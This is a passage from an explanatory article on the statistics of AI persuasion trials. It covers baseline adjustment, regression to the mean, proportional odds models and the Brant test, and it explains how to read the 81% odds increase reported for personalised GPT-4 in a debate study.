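| 60, then 68 | +8 | 70, then 62 | −8 |
| Average: 40, then 54 | +14 | Average: 50, then 52 | +2 |

By bad luck, the people who talked with the persuasive model started 10 points lower. An analyst could estimate the effect in three ways:

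1. Final rating alone: 54 − 52 = 2 points.
2. Change score, which is the final rating minus the first: 14 − 2 = 12 points.
3. Final rating adjusted for the first: 8 points.

The third estimate uses a regression to measure how strongly first ratings predict final ones. Within each group in this example, people who started 10 points higher ended 6 points higher on average. The persuasive group started 10 points lower, so without persuasion we would expect it to end 6 points lower. It ended 2 points higher, so the estimated effect is 2 + 6 = 8 points.

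The final rating alone does not correct for the control group's head start. The change score overcorrects, because it assumes that a person who starts 10 points lower would also end 10 points lower. For the adjusted estimate, the size of the correction is estimated from the data. This estimate is also the most precise of the three here, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the change score and 6.4 for the final rating alone.

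If researchers repeated the random assignment many times, all three methods would give the same answer on average. In a single trial they can differ a great deal, as here, so researchers should choose one in advance. The number of people each needs for the same precision depends on the correlation between the two ratings:

| Correlation | Final rating alone | Change score | Adjusted final rating |
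|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 600 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 190 |

These figures assume that ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation. When the correlation between the two ratings is below 0.5, a change score is less precise than the final rating alone, because it combines the noise of both ratings. Adjusting for the first rating is never noticeably less precise than the alternatives in a trial of reasonable size.

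Both of Orchinik and Rand's registered analyses adjust for the initial rating. In the first study, the outcome is the final average of five answers, adjusted for the initial average. In the second, the outcome is the change in a single answer. Because the second regression also includes the initial rating as a predictor, using the change instead of the final rating as the outcome makes essentially no difference to the estimated effect.

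### Why extreme ratings drift back

In the invented control group, the people who started at 30 and 40 went up and the person who started at 70 went down, although nobody had tried to persuade them. This is regression to the mean. A rating depends partly on what someone thinks and partly on temporary factors, such as their mood or a misreading. Some people who give very low ratings would normally give higher ones, and they will probably do so when they answer again.

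If ratings are equally spread out both times and the average stays the same, the expected final rating is:

average + r × (first rating − average)

If ratings average 50 and the correlation between ratings before and after is 0.8, people who start at 80 will end at 74 on average, even after a chat about an unrelated topic such as pets. When an analyst looks only at people who began with strong views, any softening after they talk with a chatbot may just be this regression to the mean.

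Orchinik and Rand's design worsens the effect of regression to the mean on raw changes. Their AI argued for more agreement when a person's first rating was below 40, for less when it was above 60, and in a randomly chosen direction when it was between 40 and 60. The AI therefore pushed nearly everyone with a clear opinion in the direction their rating would have drifted anyway. Among people who saw no warning, opinions moved 8.4 points towards the AI's side, but the researchers acknowledge that such changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. Their comparison between people who did and did not see a warning is still fair, because regression to the mean affects both groups.

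Regression to the mean complicates the headline figure, a 48.1% reduction in opinion change when people were warned. Suppose people move 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and 2 points in each case are regression to the mean. The measured change has fallen by 50%, but persuasion has fallen from 6 points to 2, or by 67%. If the studies' measurements included regression to the mean in this way, the warnings reduced persuasion by more than 48.1%.

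In the debate trial, this drift should roughly cancel out. About half the people who started at 5 faced an opponent who argued against the proposition, so falling back to 4 counted as movement towards the opponent for them and away from the opponent for the other half.

### People who already agree

Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move at most 5 points toward the persuader's position. A brilliant argument and a decent one may both take that person to 100, in which case the trial will show no difference between them (a ceiling effect).

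Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, but 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers suggest that people who already agreed had less room to change. That may not be the whole explanation, since a person who starts at 80 could still rise by 20 points. People who already support a policy have probably also heard many of the arguments for it, so an AI that supplies more of them has less to add.

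The average effect depends partly on participants' opinions before the conversation. Two trials of the same chatbot can give different results if one recruited more people who already agreed, and readers can check for this only if the researchers report the ratings participants gave beforehand.

### One question or five, 5 steps or 101

People can easily misread a single question, and its wording can affect their answers. Averaging several questions about the same attitude cancels some of this noise. If five equally noisy questions correlate at 0.5 with each other, their average has 60% of the variance of one question. If the conversation also moves all five answers by the same amount, a trial that analyses final ratings needs 40% fewer people than it would with one question.

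The drawback of averaging is that if the conversation moves only one of the five answers, the effect on the average is a fifth as large. In their first study, Orchinik and Rand asked participants about denser housing in their neighbourhood, zoning reform, preservation versus new construction, slower affordable building versus faster building, and a choice between two charities. Someone who switches charity moves that answer by 100 points and the average by 20. The other four answers would each have to shift by 25 points to move the average as much.

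Averaging five questions seems to have made the estimate more precise. The 95% interval for the warning's effect was about ±1.1 points in the first study and ±3.3 in the second, which used one question. The second study had roughly 400 people per group instead of 1,000, but the smaller groups alone would have widened the interval only to about ±1.7. The second study also spread its participants over 15 political questions, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

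The number of steps on the scale matters for similar reasons. Suppose opinions lie between 0 and 100 and people report them in five equal bands. If everyone moves up by 10 points, about half will cross into a new band and the rest will give the same answer as before. The average change is still about right, but the rounding adds noise to both ratings. With a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings on the finer scale, a trial that uses the five bands needs about 24% more people than one that uses the finer scale.

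In practice, a 0 to 100 scale adds less precision than its number of options suggests, because many people choose round numbers such as 50 or 75. Five labelled steps are also easier to interpret, since a reader knows what "agree" means but not what 68 means. A 0 to 100 scale doesn't guarantee equal spacing either, since moving from 45 to 55 crosses the midpoint and may mean more to someone than moving from 75 to 85.

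### "Did they move?"

Counting how many people moved towards the persuader simplifies the result but loses information, because it treats a shift of 24 points the same as one of 2, and no shift the same as a shift away. Among the ten invented people, all five in the persuasive group and three of the five in the control group moved towards the persuader.

Recording only the direction of each person's change can reverse the ranking of two persuaders. Suppose persuader A moves 60 out of 100 people by 2 points each, while persuader B moves 40 out of 100 by 30 points each, and nobody else changes. A has moved more people, but the average change is 1.2 points for A and 12 for B. If changes follow a bell curve centred near zero, a trial that records only their direction also needs about 57% more people to detect a small effect than one that records their size.

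Counting the people who cross a threshold is more useful when the threshold matters, as in a referendum. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some people near the middle would have crossed over without hearing any arguments, so the difference between the AI and humans (16.5 percentage points, with an interval from 12.9 to 20.1) is more informative than the 48%.

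Salvi and colleagues used another yes-or-no outcome, which they call opinion fluidity, to record whether people changed their rating at all. People also reported, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they had already thought about the topic. Each extra point was associated with 11.0% lower odds of changing their rating, though the interval ran from 22.4% lower to 1.9% higher.

Fluidity does not show who persuaded whom. A debater who draws half the audience closer gets the same score as one who drives half the audience away. A persuader who stops people from hardening their views could lower fluidity, because more people would end where they began. The measure also depends heavily on the scale. On a slider with 101 steps, almost anyone who doesn't return it to exactly the same position is counted as having a fluid opinion.

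## How do agreement ratings become an odds ratio?

The odds ratio of 1.83 in the invented trial about cars came from a table with two outcomes, but a rating from 1 to 5 has five. An analyst can use the proportional odds model, a regression that estimates one odds ratio across every possible cut between low and high ratings, instead of merging the ratings into two groups at a single cut. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe it as the most common way to analyse ordered outcomes in randomised trials in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*.

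### Four cuts and one odds ratio

A scale from 1 to 5 has four cuts: above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. Suppose 20% of a comparison group gives each rating. Then 80% of the group is above the first cut, and the odds of being above it are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The model assumes that treatment multiplies the odds at every cut by the same number. With the debate trial's odds ratio of 1.812, the calculation is:

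| Cut | Comparison group above it | Odds | Odds × 1.812 | Treated group above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 80% | 4.00 | 7.25 | 87.9% |
| Above 2 | 60% | 1.50 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| Above 3 | 40% | 0.67 | 1.21 | 54.7% |
| Above 4 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 31.2% |

The last column turns odds back into percentages by dividing the odds by the odds plus 1. Subtracting each row from the one above it then gives the share of people who choose each rating:

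| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.00 |
| Treated group | 12.1% | 14.8% | 18.4% | 23.5% | 31.2% | 3.47 |

The odds rise by the same factor at every cut, but the percentage-point increase varies. The share of people above 3 rises by 14.7 percentage points and the share above 1 by only 7.9, because most people were already above 1.

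As an equation, the proportional odds model is:

log[P(Y above a) / P(Y at or below a)] = c_a + βT + terms for the baseline rating

Y is the final rating, a is the cut (1, 2, 3 or 4), and T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the comparison group. Each cut has its own constant, c_a, because fewer people are above 4 than above 1. Without the baseline terms, the constants in the example are 1.39, 0.41, −0.41 and −1.39, the logarithms of the four odds. The treatment coefficient, β, has no subscript because it shifts all four log odds by the same amount. Adding β to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^β, which is the odds ratio. Here β is 0.594, so the odds ratio is about 1.812, an increase in the odds of about 81.2%.

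In a real trial, software searches for the constants and coefficients that make the observed ratings most probable, and calculates the confidence interval on the log scale. The interval Salvi and colleagues reported, from +26.0% to +160.7%, is lopsided around +81.2% because it has been converted back from logarithms, where it is 0.594 plus or minus 0.364.

A trial needs fewer participants if it uses all four cuts. When 20% of people give each rating and the odds ratio is the same at every cut, a trial needs about a third more people for the same power if it counts only ratings above 3, and about twice as many if it counts only ratings of 5.

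Selman and colleagues point out that merging neighbouring categories does not change the odds ratio the method is meant to estimate. Reversing the scale changes only the sign of β. If the odds of higher agreement are 1.812 times as high, the odds of lower agreement are 1 / 1.812 = 0.55 times as high.

### A hidden scale behind the ratings

We can also understand the equation by imagining that each person's agreement lies on a hidden continuous scale. Thresholds divide this scale into five regions, and people report the number of the region they are in. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) describes this setup for a hidden variable that follows a normal distribution. The proportional odds model uses the logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but somewhat heavier tails.

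In the example with 20% of responses at each rating, the thresholds lie at −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. The region for a rating of 3 is 0.81 units wide, and those for 2 and 4 are 0.98 units wide. The regression estimates these widths, so the step from 1 to 2 doesn't have to mean as much as the step from 3 to 4. Treatment moves the whole distribution up by β, or 0.594 units, but leaves the thresholds in place, so some people who would have answered 3 now answer 4.

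The thresholds depend on the shape chosen for the hidden distribution, and no one can check that shape directly. An analyst who doubts that people have a precise hidden level of agreement can ignore that idea and treat the equation as a description of odds.

### What if the cuts disagree?

The claim that one odds ratio fits every cut is the proportional odds assumption. Schnuerch and colleagues invented two sets of answers that show how it can fail. In both, 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". The odds ratios below compare students with Marines:

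| Cut | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| More than never | 1.71 | 12.67 |
| More than rarely | 1.83 | 5.97 |
| More than sometimes | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Always | 2.25 | 0.58 |

In Scenario I the odds ratios are similar enough for one number to describe them fairly well. In Scenario II students are sadder at the first three cuts, but fewer of them are always sad. A chatbot could produce a similar pattern by winning over opponents of a policy while weakening the support of its keenest supporters. A single odds ratio would average these effects and hide the drop in strong support.

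Selman and colleagues simulated two-group trials under 162 scenarios, with outcomes of 3, 7 or 11 categories, to find out how much it matters if the proportional odds assumption fails. The proportional odds model performed best when the assumption held. When it failed, the model's estimates could be biased and its intervals too often missed the true value, particularly with larger effects and more categories.

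Their main alternative is the partial proportional odds model, which gives some predictors a separate coefficient at each cut. Its estimates had negligible bias in most scenarios, but it did worse when some categories contained few people. Because the coefficients are separate, it can also produce impossible results, such as a higher probability of a rating above 4 than above 3. The smallest simulated trial had 1,500 people, twice the number of observations in the debate trial, so sparse categories could be a bigger problem in the debate trial than in most of the simulations.

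### The Brant test

Researchers often check the proportional odds assumption with the Brant test. They run a separate yes-or-no regression at each cut in the rating scale and compare each predictor's coefficients across the cuts. If the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain, the assumption fails for that predictor.

In the less clear version of the trial about cars, 45 of 100 treated participants and 40 of 100 control participants ended above 3, including 21 treated and 10 control participants who ended at 5. The odds ratio is 1.23 at the lower cut and 2.39 at the higher one. Their logarithms differ by 0.67, with a standard error of 0.38 after allowing for the same people appearing in both comparisons. The p-value is about 0.08, so we do not reject the assumption that the odds ratio is the same at both cuts, although one estimate is nearly twice the other. Merging ratings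 1 to 3 and fitting a proportional odds model to the three resulting categories gives an odds ratio of about 1.4.

With 200 people, passing the test is weak evidence that the odds ratios are equal. In a very large trial, the test will reject the assumption that they are equal over differences too small to matter. Reporting the separate odds ratios alongside the test lets readers see how far apart they are.

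Salvi and colleagues published the test's results in their working paper, from the sample of 820 people:

| Predictor | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without personal data | 5.93 | 0.12 |
| Human with personal data | 7.43 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 3.47 | 0.32 |
| Starting at 2 rather than 1 | 29.13 | below 0.0001 |
| Starting at 3 rather than 2 | 19.57 | below 0.001 |
| Starting at 4 rather than 3 | 11.15 | 0.01 |
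| Starting at 5 rather than 4 | 33.04 | below 0.0001 |

Chi-squared measures how much a predictor's coefficients differ between cuts. With four cuts, a value above 7.81 is significant at the 5% level. All four comparisons of starting ratings failed the test, and none of the three treatments did. (The working paper's tables label the starting ratings "post", apparently by mistake.)

The treatments' results do not rule out real differences between the cuts. With 150 people in one group and 300 in the other, the margin of error for the odds ratio at a single cut is a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.6 in either direction, before any adjustment for first ratings. If the true ratio were 1.8 at every cut, estimates of 1.2 at one cut and 2.7 at another would not be surprising. The 81.2% is therefore best read as an average over the four cuts.

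### Why the debate trial let the baseline vary

It isn't surprising that the first rating fails the test, because most people end a ten-minute debate close to where they began. Starting at 1 rather than 2 therefore matters a great deal for whether someone finishes above 1, but much less for whether they finish at 5.

In the working paper's coefficients, people who started at 2 had about 6.5 times the odds of finishing above 1 as people who started at 1, but there was no clear difference between the two groups in the odds of finishing at 5. People who started at 5 had about 7 times the odds of finishing there as people who started at 4. A proportional odds model would have had to replace such different ratios with a single ratio for each step between starting ratings, applied at every finishing threshold.

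Salvi and colleagues therefore used a partial proportional odds model in which the baseline coefficients vary by cut and the treatment coefficients do not:

log[P(Y above a) / P(Y at or below a)] = c_a + β₁T₁ + β₂T₂ + β₃T₃ + γ_a1 B₁ + γ_a2 B₂ + γ_a3 B₃ + γ_a4 B₄

T₁ to T₃ indicate the three types of opponent that the researchers compared with an ordinary human. B₁ to B₄ describe the first rating. The regression has 4 constants, 3 treatment coefficients and 16 baseline coefficients. Separate treatment coefficients at each cut would have added 9 more, and each would have been less precise than the single estimate.

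Entering the first rating as a number from 1 to 5 would have assumed that each step on it has the same effect. Salvi and colleagues instead used backward difference coding, in which each coefficient compares one starting rating with the one just below it:

| First rating | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ | B₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
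| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Only B₁ changes between the rows for 1 and 2, and it changes by exactly 1, so γ_a1 is the difference in log odds between people who started at 2 and people who started at 1. This coding makes the coefficients easier to read, but a yes-or-no indicator for each starting rating would give the same treatment estimate.

The working paper by Salvi and colleagues arranges the signs in this equation differently. It puts the odds of being at or below the cut on the left, and a minus sign before the treatment terms. A positive treatment coefficient still means more agreement with the opponent, but a negative baseline coefficient means that people who started higher also tended to finish higher.

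### A misprint in the odds ratio

The working paper also prints an expression for the treatment coefficient that mixes the two groups. It divides the treated group's probability of being above the cut by the comparison group's probability of being at or below it. The correct expression compares the odds within each group:

β = log{ [P(Y above a, treated) / P(Y at or below a, treated)] / [P(Y above a, comparison) / P(Y at or below a, comparison)] }

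where both groups have the same first rating.

The worked example shows that the printed version can't be right. At the cut above 3, it gives 0.547 / 0.60 = 0.91, which would mean that personalised GPT-4 slightly lowered agreement. At the cut above 1, it gives 0.879 / 0.20 = 4.4. A treatment with no effect should give 1, but at that cut it would give 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The misprint doesn't affect the results, because the researchers calculated the percentage change in odds from the fitted coefficient.

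The condition that both groups have the same first rating affects the size of the odds ratio. Kurz (2023) warns in *Causal inference with ordinal regression* that ordinal regressions create particular challenges for causal inference. With any odds ratio, the ratio for a whole sample can be smaller than the ratio in every part of it, even in a perfectly randomised trial.

Suppose half the participants start out opposed to a proposition and half in favour. Without persuasion, 20% of those opposed and 80% of those in favour would end up agreeing, or 50% overall. If persuasion multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.812 in each half, 31.2% and 87.9% agree, or 59.5% overall. The odds ratio for the whole sample is then (0.595 / 0.405) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.47. Both odds ratios are correct, but 1.812 applies only when comparing people with the same starting opinion. Two analyses of the same trial can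 therefore report noticeably different odds ratios if only one adjusts for first ratings.

### Two ratings from one debate

The basic regression assumes that observations are independent. In a debate between two people, each person supplies an observation, and each has read the other's arguments. If a friendly exchange makes both more willing to give ground, their changes in opinion will be similar, and they will provide less information than two people from separate debates. Their opinions could also move in opposite directions, for example if the better debater persuades her opponent and becomes more confident of her own case.

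Salvi and colleagues allowed for this with clustered standard errors, using a method that Liang and Zeger published in 1986. The ordinary calculation treats each person's deviation from the regression's prediction as independent. The clustered version adds up the deviations within each debate and then measures how much the totals vary between debates. The standard errors grow if opponents tend to deviate in the same direction, because the totals then vary more, and shrink if they tend to deviate in opposite directions. Clustering does not change the estimated odds ratio.

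Clustering in pairs multiplies the variance of a simple average by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two opponents. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 people in ordinary human debates provide about as much information as 250 independent people. This has little effect on the comparison with personalised GPT-4, because most of the uncertainty there comes from the 150 people who debated GPT-4, each in a separate debate. By a rough calculation for averages, a correlation of 0.2 would widen the interval by about 3%, and a perfect correlation would widen it by about 15%.

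The trial's design determines which observations belong together. In the trial by Aldahoul and colleagues, each person gave about four answers. Someone who generally favours conservative policies will tend to give several conservative answers, so the participant is the natural cluster.

A mixed-effects regression handles such groups differently, by estimating how much they vary. The earlier equation for a trial with many topics has an ordinal version:

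log[P(Y above a) / P(Y at or below a)] = c_a + u_j + (β + b_j)T + terms for the baseline rating

Here u_j and b_j are topic j's departures from the typical level of agreement and the typical effect. If β is 0.594 and the b_j have a standard deviation of 0.3, the odds ratio is about 1.8 on a typical topic and between 1.0 and 3.3 on 95% of topics. Clustering by debate alone would not show this spread. Researchers can add similar terms for participants or persuaders. With such terms in the model, the odds ratio compares treated and untreated people on the same topic or with the same persuader, and it tends to be further from 1 than the ratio for the sample as a whole.

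### Is it wrong to treat ratings as numbers?

A simpler approach would be to average the ratings and compare the groups with an ordinary linear regression, as psychologists usually do. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles that mentioned Likert scales in three leading psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) treated the ratings as numbers.

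Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ratings as numbers can produce false positives, miss real effects and even reverse the order of two groups. They argue that averaging several ratings does not solve these problems, and that an analyst who uses this approach has no sure way to detect them. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) repeat the warning in a tutorial on ordinal regression, which Salvi and colleagues cite to support their choice of method.

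A reversal can happen when opinions are much more spread out in one group than in the other. Suppose hidden agreement follows a bell curve and people report the nearest whole number from 1 to 5:

| | Hidden average | Hidden standard deviation | Rating above 3 | Rating of 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4.4 | 0.6 | 93% | 43% | 4.37 |
| Chatbot B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 69% | 57% | 3.93 |

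Chatbot B produces a higher hidden average than chatbot A but a lower average rating. The scale stops at 5, so it understates how much B's most enthusiastic listeners agree, while the low ratings from B's hostile listeners count in full.

An ordinary proportional odds model would not recover the hidden order either, because it assumes that opinions are equally spread in both groups. The odds ratio for B relative to A is 0.16 for a rating above 3 and 1.7 for a rating above 4, so no single ratio would describe the data well. The analyst would need a regression that also lets the spread differ between groups.

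It's also debatable whether B is the better persuader. Its hidden average is higher only because the bell curve puts many of the people who answered 5 far above 5, and the ratings don't show how far above 5 they are. A campaign that wants as many people as possible to agree would choose A. So when the average rating and the hidden average disagree, the hidden average isn't always the better guide.

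One argument for linear regression is that random assignment makes the difference between two average ratings a fair estimate of the treatment's average effect on ratings, even if the ratings don't follow a bell curve. Another is that readers understand "0.36 points on a five-point scale" more easily than a ratio of odds. Schnuerch and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Norman as a defence of using such methods on ratings.

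The remaining objection is that the steps between ratings may not be equally wide. How much this matters depends on how treatment changes the share of people above each of the four cuts. The average rating equals 1 plus the sum of these shares, which in the comparison group of the first example is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3. Unequal step widths only weight the shares differently. If treatment raises the share above every cut, the average rises whatever the widths, and linear and ordinal analyses should agree on the direction.

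If treatment raises some shares and lowers others, the direction of the effect can depend on the widths of the steps between answers. In the second scenario with Marines and students, the students' average is higher, at 3.62 compared with 2.75. The step from "often" to "always" would have to be nearly ten times as wide as each of the others to reverse that order. But the averages don't show that more Marines than students were always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore recommend first checking whether one group is higher at every cut, and comparing averages only if it is. Their objection also applies to rank-based tests, which many textbooks recommend for ordinal data, because these tests also reduce each group to a single tendency.

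### Do the two methods agree in the debate trial?

Salvi and colleagues' linear regression gave almost as strong evidence of an advantage for personalised GPT-4 as their ordinal regression. The ordinal estimate is about 3.2 standard errors from zero on the log scale, and the linear estimate of 0.36 points is about 2.9 standard errors from zero. Neither regression found a significant difference for the other two types of opponent.

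The conditions for a reversal also seem absent. In the working paper by Salvi and colleagues, changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 1.25 among people who debated an ordinary human and 1.18 among those who debated personalised GPT-4. These figures describe changes rather than final ratings, but they show no sign of a large difference in spread like the one between the two invented chatbots.

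An odds ratio of 1.812, or an 81.2% increase in odds, is compatible with the trial's linear estimate of a 0.36-point shift, because the shift an odds ratio produces depends on how the comparison group's ratings are spread. The worked example spread them evenly over all five ratings, and the odds ratio raised the average by 0.47 points. Real people with the same starting opinion are more alike. If 60% of those who start at 3 would also finish there, with 15% at 2, 15% at 4 and 5% at each end, the same odds ratio raises their average by only 0.25 points. The trial's linear estimate lies between these two figures.

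## What does an 81% increase in odds mean?

In the GPT-4 debate trial, people who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human. This figure compares odds, so it doesn't mean that 81% more people were persuaded or that the arguments were 81% more effective. Agresti and Tarantola (2018) warn in *Simple ways to interpret effects in modeling ordinal categorical data* that people without a quantitative background can misinterpret odds ratios, and they recommend adding simpler summaries based on probabilities.

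### From odds to people

To turn an odds ratio into a number of people, we need a baseline, which here is the share who would agree after debating a human. If the baseline is p, then:

new share = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p)

With a baseline of 30%, for example, the odds of agreeing are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, and odds of 0.78 correspond to a share of 43.7%. The same odds ratio gives very different results at other baselines:

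| Baseline | New share | Difference (points) | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 | 1.68 |
| 30% | 43.7% | 13.7 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 94.2% | 4.2 | 1.05 |

Statisticians call the ratio of probabilities the risk ratio. "81% more people" would require a risk ratio of 1.81, and only the 10% row comes close. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal only for rare outcomes. For example, a baseline of 1% rises to 1.8%. With a baseline above about 55%, the number of people cannot increase by 81%, because the share would exceed 100%.

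The difference in percentage points is largest when the baseline is about 43%, where it equals (√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1), or 14.8 points. So wherever we cut the scale, an odds ratio of 1.812 means that at most 15 extra people in every 100 end up above the cut.

The risk ratio also has a drawback, because it depends on whether we count the people who agree or the people who don't, whereas the odds ratio treats the two outcomes symmetrically. If 90% agree at baseline, an 81% increase in odds raises that share to 94.2%, a relative increase of 5%, while the share who don't agree falls from 10% to 5.8%, a relative drop of 42%.

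The trial's confidence interval ran from 26.0% to 160.7% higher odds. With a baseline of 50%, its two ends are also far apart in terms of people:

| Odds ratio | New share | Difference (points) | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.260 (lower end) | 55.8% | 5.8 | 1.12 |
| 1.812 (estimate) | 64.4% | 14.4 | 1.29 |
| 2.607 (upper end) | 72.3% | 22.3 | 1.45 |

To call one persuader "81% more effective" than another, we also need to know how much each persuades compared with no persuader at all. The debate trial had no control group, so we can't get either number from it. We can't use the raw averages instead, because people who debated a human moved slightly away from their opponent's view on average, and "81% more" than a negative number makes no sense.

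### How many debaters moved?

The regression in the debate trial predicts people's final ratings rather than whether their ratings went up, but the two are closely related among people who started at the same rating. For example, people who started at 3 moved towards the opponent if they finished above 3. The odds ratio applies to finishing above any given rating, so for this group the odds of moving towards the opponent were also about 1.8 times as high with personalised GPT-4.

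The working paper by Salvi and colleagues lists every coefficient in the regression for its 820 participants, where the odds ratio was 1.817. From these we can calculate the share of people that the regression expects to move in each direction. For people who started at 3 and debated a human, the log odds of finishing above 3 come to −1.71, or 15.3%. Multiplying the odds by 1.817 gives 24.7% for personalised GPT-4. The ratings below are aligned, so that 5 is closest to the opponent's side:

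| First rating | Moved towards opponent: human | Moved towards opponent: GPT-4 | Moved away: human | Moved away: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 46.9% | – | – |
| 2 | 34.7% | 49.1% | 24.0% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 24.7% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 15.4% | 49.4% | 34.9% |
| 5 | – | – | 58.2% | 43.4% |

By these estimates, personalised GPT-4 moved between 42% and 69% more people towards its side than a human did, depending on where they started, but never 81% more. These are predictions from a regression that applies one odds ratio to everyone, so the actual counts would be more uneven. The predictions are also uncertain. Among people who started at 3, the working paper's confidence interval corresponds to between 18.5% and 32.0% moving towards GPT-4's side, holding the figure for human opponents at 15.3%.

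### The same odds ratio can mean winning people over or losing fewer

An odds ratio compares two groups after the debate, and doesn't show whether either group moved towards the persuader. Suppose that half of the people in each group agree with the persuader beforehand. All three of these outcomes give an odds ratio of 1.812:

| What happens | Agree after debating a human | Agree after debating GPT-4 |
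|---|---|---|
| The human has no effect and GPT-4 wins people over | 50.0% | 64.4% |
| The human drives people away and GPT-4 has no effect | 35.6% | 50.0% |
| Both drive people away | 20.0% | 31.2% |

"81% higher odds of agreement" would be a correct description whether GPT-4 won people over or drove them away, but a campaign would want to use the model only in the first case.

In the debate trial, GPT-4 seems to have both led more people to move towards its position and led fewer to move away, and the regression suggests that the balance between these effects depended on where people started. Among those who started at 2, GPT-4 raised the share who moved towards its position by about 14 percentage points and lowered the share who moved away by about 9. Among those who started at 4, it raised the first share by 6 points and lowered the second by 14.

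People who started at 4 already leaned towards their opponent's side, and had just spent ten minutes arguing against it. About half of those who debated a human became less favourable to that side. Some of this is regression to the mean, which would have happened with any opponent. GPT-4's advantage among these people was mostly that fewer of them became less favourable to its side, which few readers would picture on hearing that an AI is "more persuasive".

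### Where does "64.4% of the time" come from?

Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a percentage in the abstract of their journal article. They write that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time in "debate pairs where AI and humans were not equally persuasive".

Nobody in the trial debated both GPT-4 and a human, so these pairs are imaginary. We pair one person who debated personalised GPT-4 with another who debated a human and gave the same first rating, then see whose final rating is closer to their opponent's side. If the final ratings are equal, the pair is tied and we leave it out.

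The figure matches a simple formula:

OR / (1 + OR) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%

This formula is exact for a yes-or-no outcome. Let p be the share who agree after debating a human and q the share who agree after debating GPT-4. A pair is untied only if one person agrees and the other doesn't. The probability that only the person who debated GPT-4 agrees is q(1 − p), and the probability that only the other person agrees is p(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives:

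q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q)] = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] = OR

So for every untied pair in which the human was more persuasive, there are 1.812 in which GPT-4 was. GPT-4's share of untied pairs is therefore 1.812 out of 2.812, or 64.4%, whatever the baseline. The first table of this section shows the same percentage for a baseline of 50%, because the odds there are 1 and multiplying them by 1.812 gives the same fraction.

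The trial's outcome had five categories, however, and there the formula is only approximate. In the example from the previous section, 20% of the comparison group gave each rating. To find the probability that the treated person's rating is higher, we take each rating the comparison person might give and look up the share of treated people above it:

0.20 × (87.9% + 73.1% + 54.7% + 31.2%) = 49.4%

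The two people tie in 20% of pairs, because a fifth of the comparison group gave each rating. The comparison person is higher in the remaining 30.6%. Excluding ties, the treated person is higher in 49.4 / 80 = 61.7% of pairs.

On a continuous scale there are no ties at all. Suppose we pick a random person who debated a human. The share of the human group above that person is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The share of the GPT-4 group above the same person follows from the conversion formula at the start of this section. Averaging that share over all possible baselines gives:

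OR × (OR − 1 − ln OR) / (OR − 1)² = 59.8%

This is exact if agreement on the hidden scale follows a logistic distribution, as it does in the proportional odds model. Here are the results side by side, together with an estimate for the real trial that uses the working paper's coefficients:

| Outcome | GPT-4 higher | Tied | Human higher | GPT-4's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, baseline 30% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 16.9% | 64.4% |
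| Five ratings, evenly spread | 49.4% | 20.0% | 30.6% | 61.7% |
| Debate trial, people who started at 3 | 40.7% | 35.0% | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| Continuous scale | 59.8% | 0% | 40.2% | 59.8% |

GPT-4's share falls as the scale becomes finer because a finer scale breaks ties, and the pairs that were tied split more evenly than the rest. The 64.4% is therefore about two or three percentage points too high for a five-point scale. Leaving out ties matters more, because among people who started at neutral, personalised GPT-4 comes out ahead in only about 41% of all pairs, far less than "64.4% of the time".

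### Probability of superiority

Statisticians have long used the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another, often called the probability of superiority. Agresti and Kateri (2017), in *Ordinal Probability Effect Measures for Group Comparisons in Multinomial Cumulative Link Models*, adapt it to regressions for ordered ratings. They propose two versions that keep the ties:

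Δ = P(treated higher) − P(comparison higher)

γ = P(treated higher) + ½ × P(tied)

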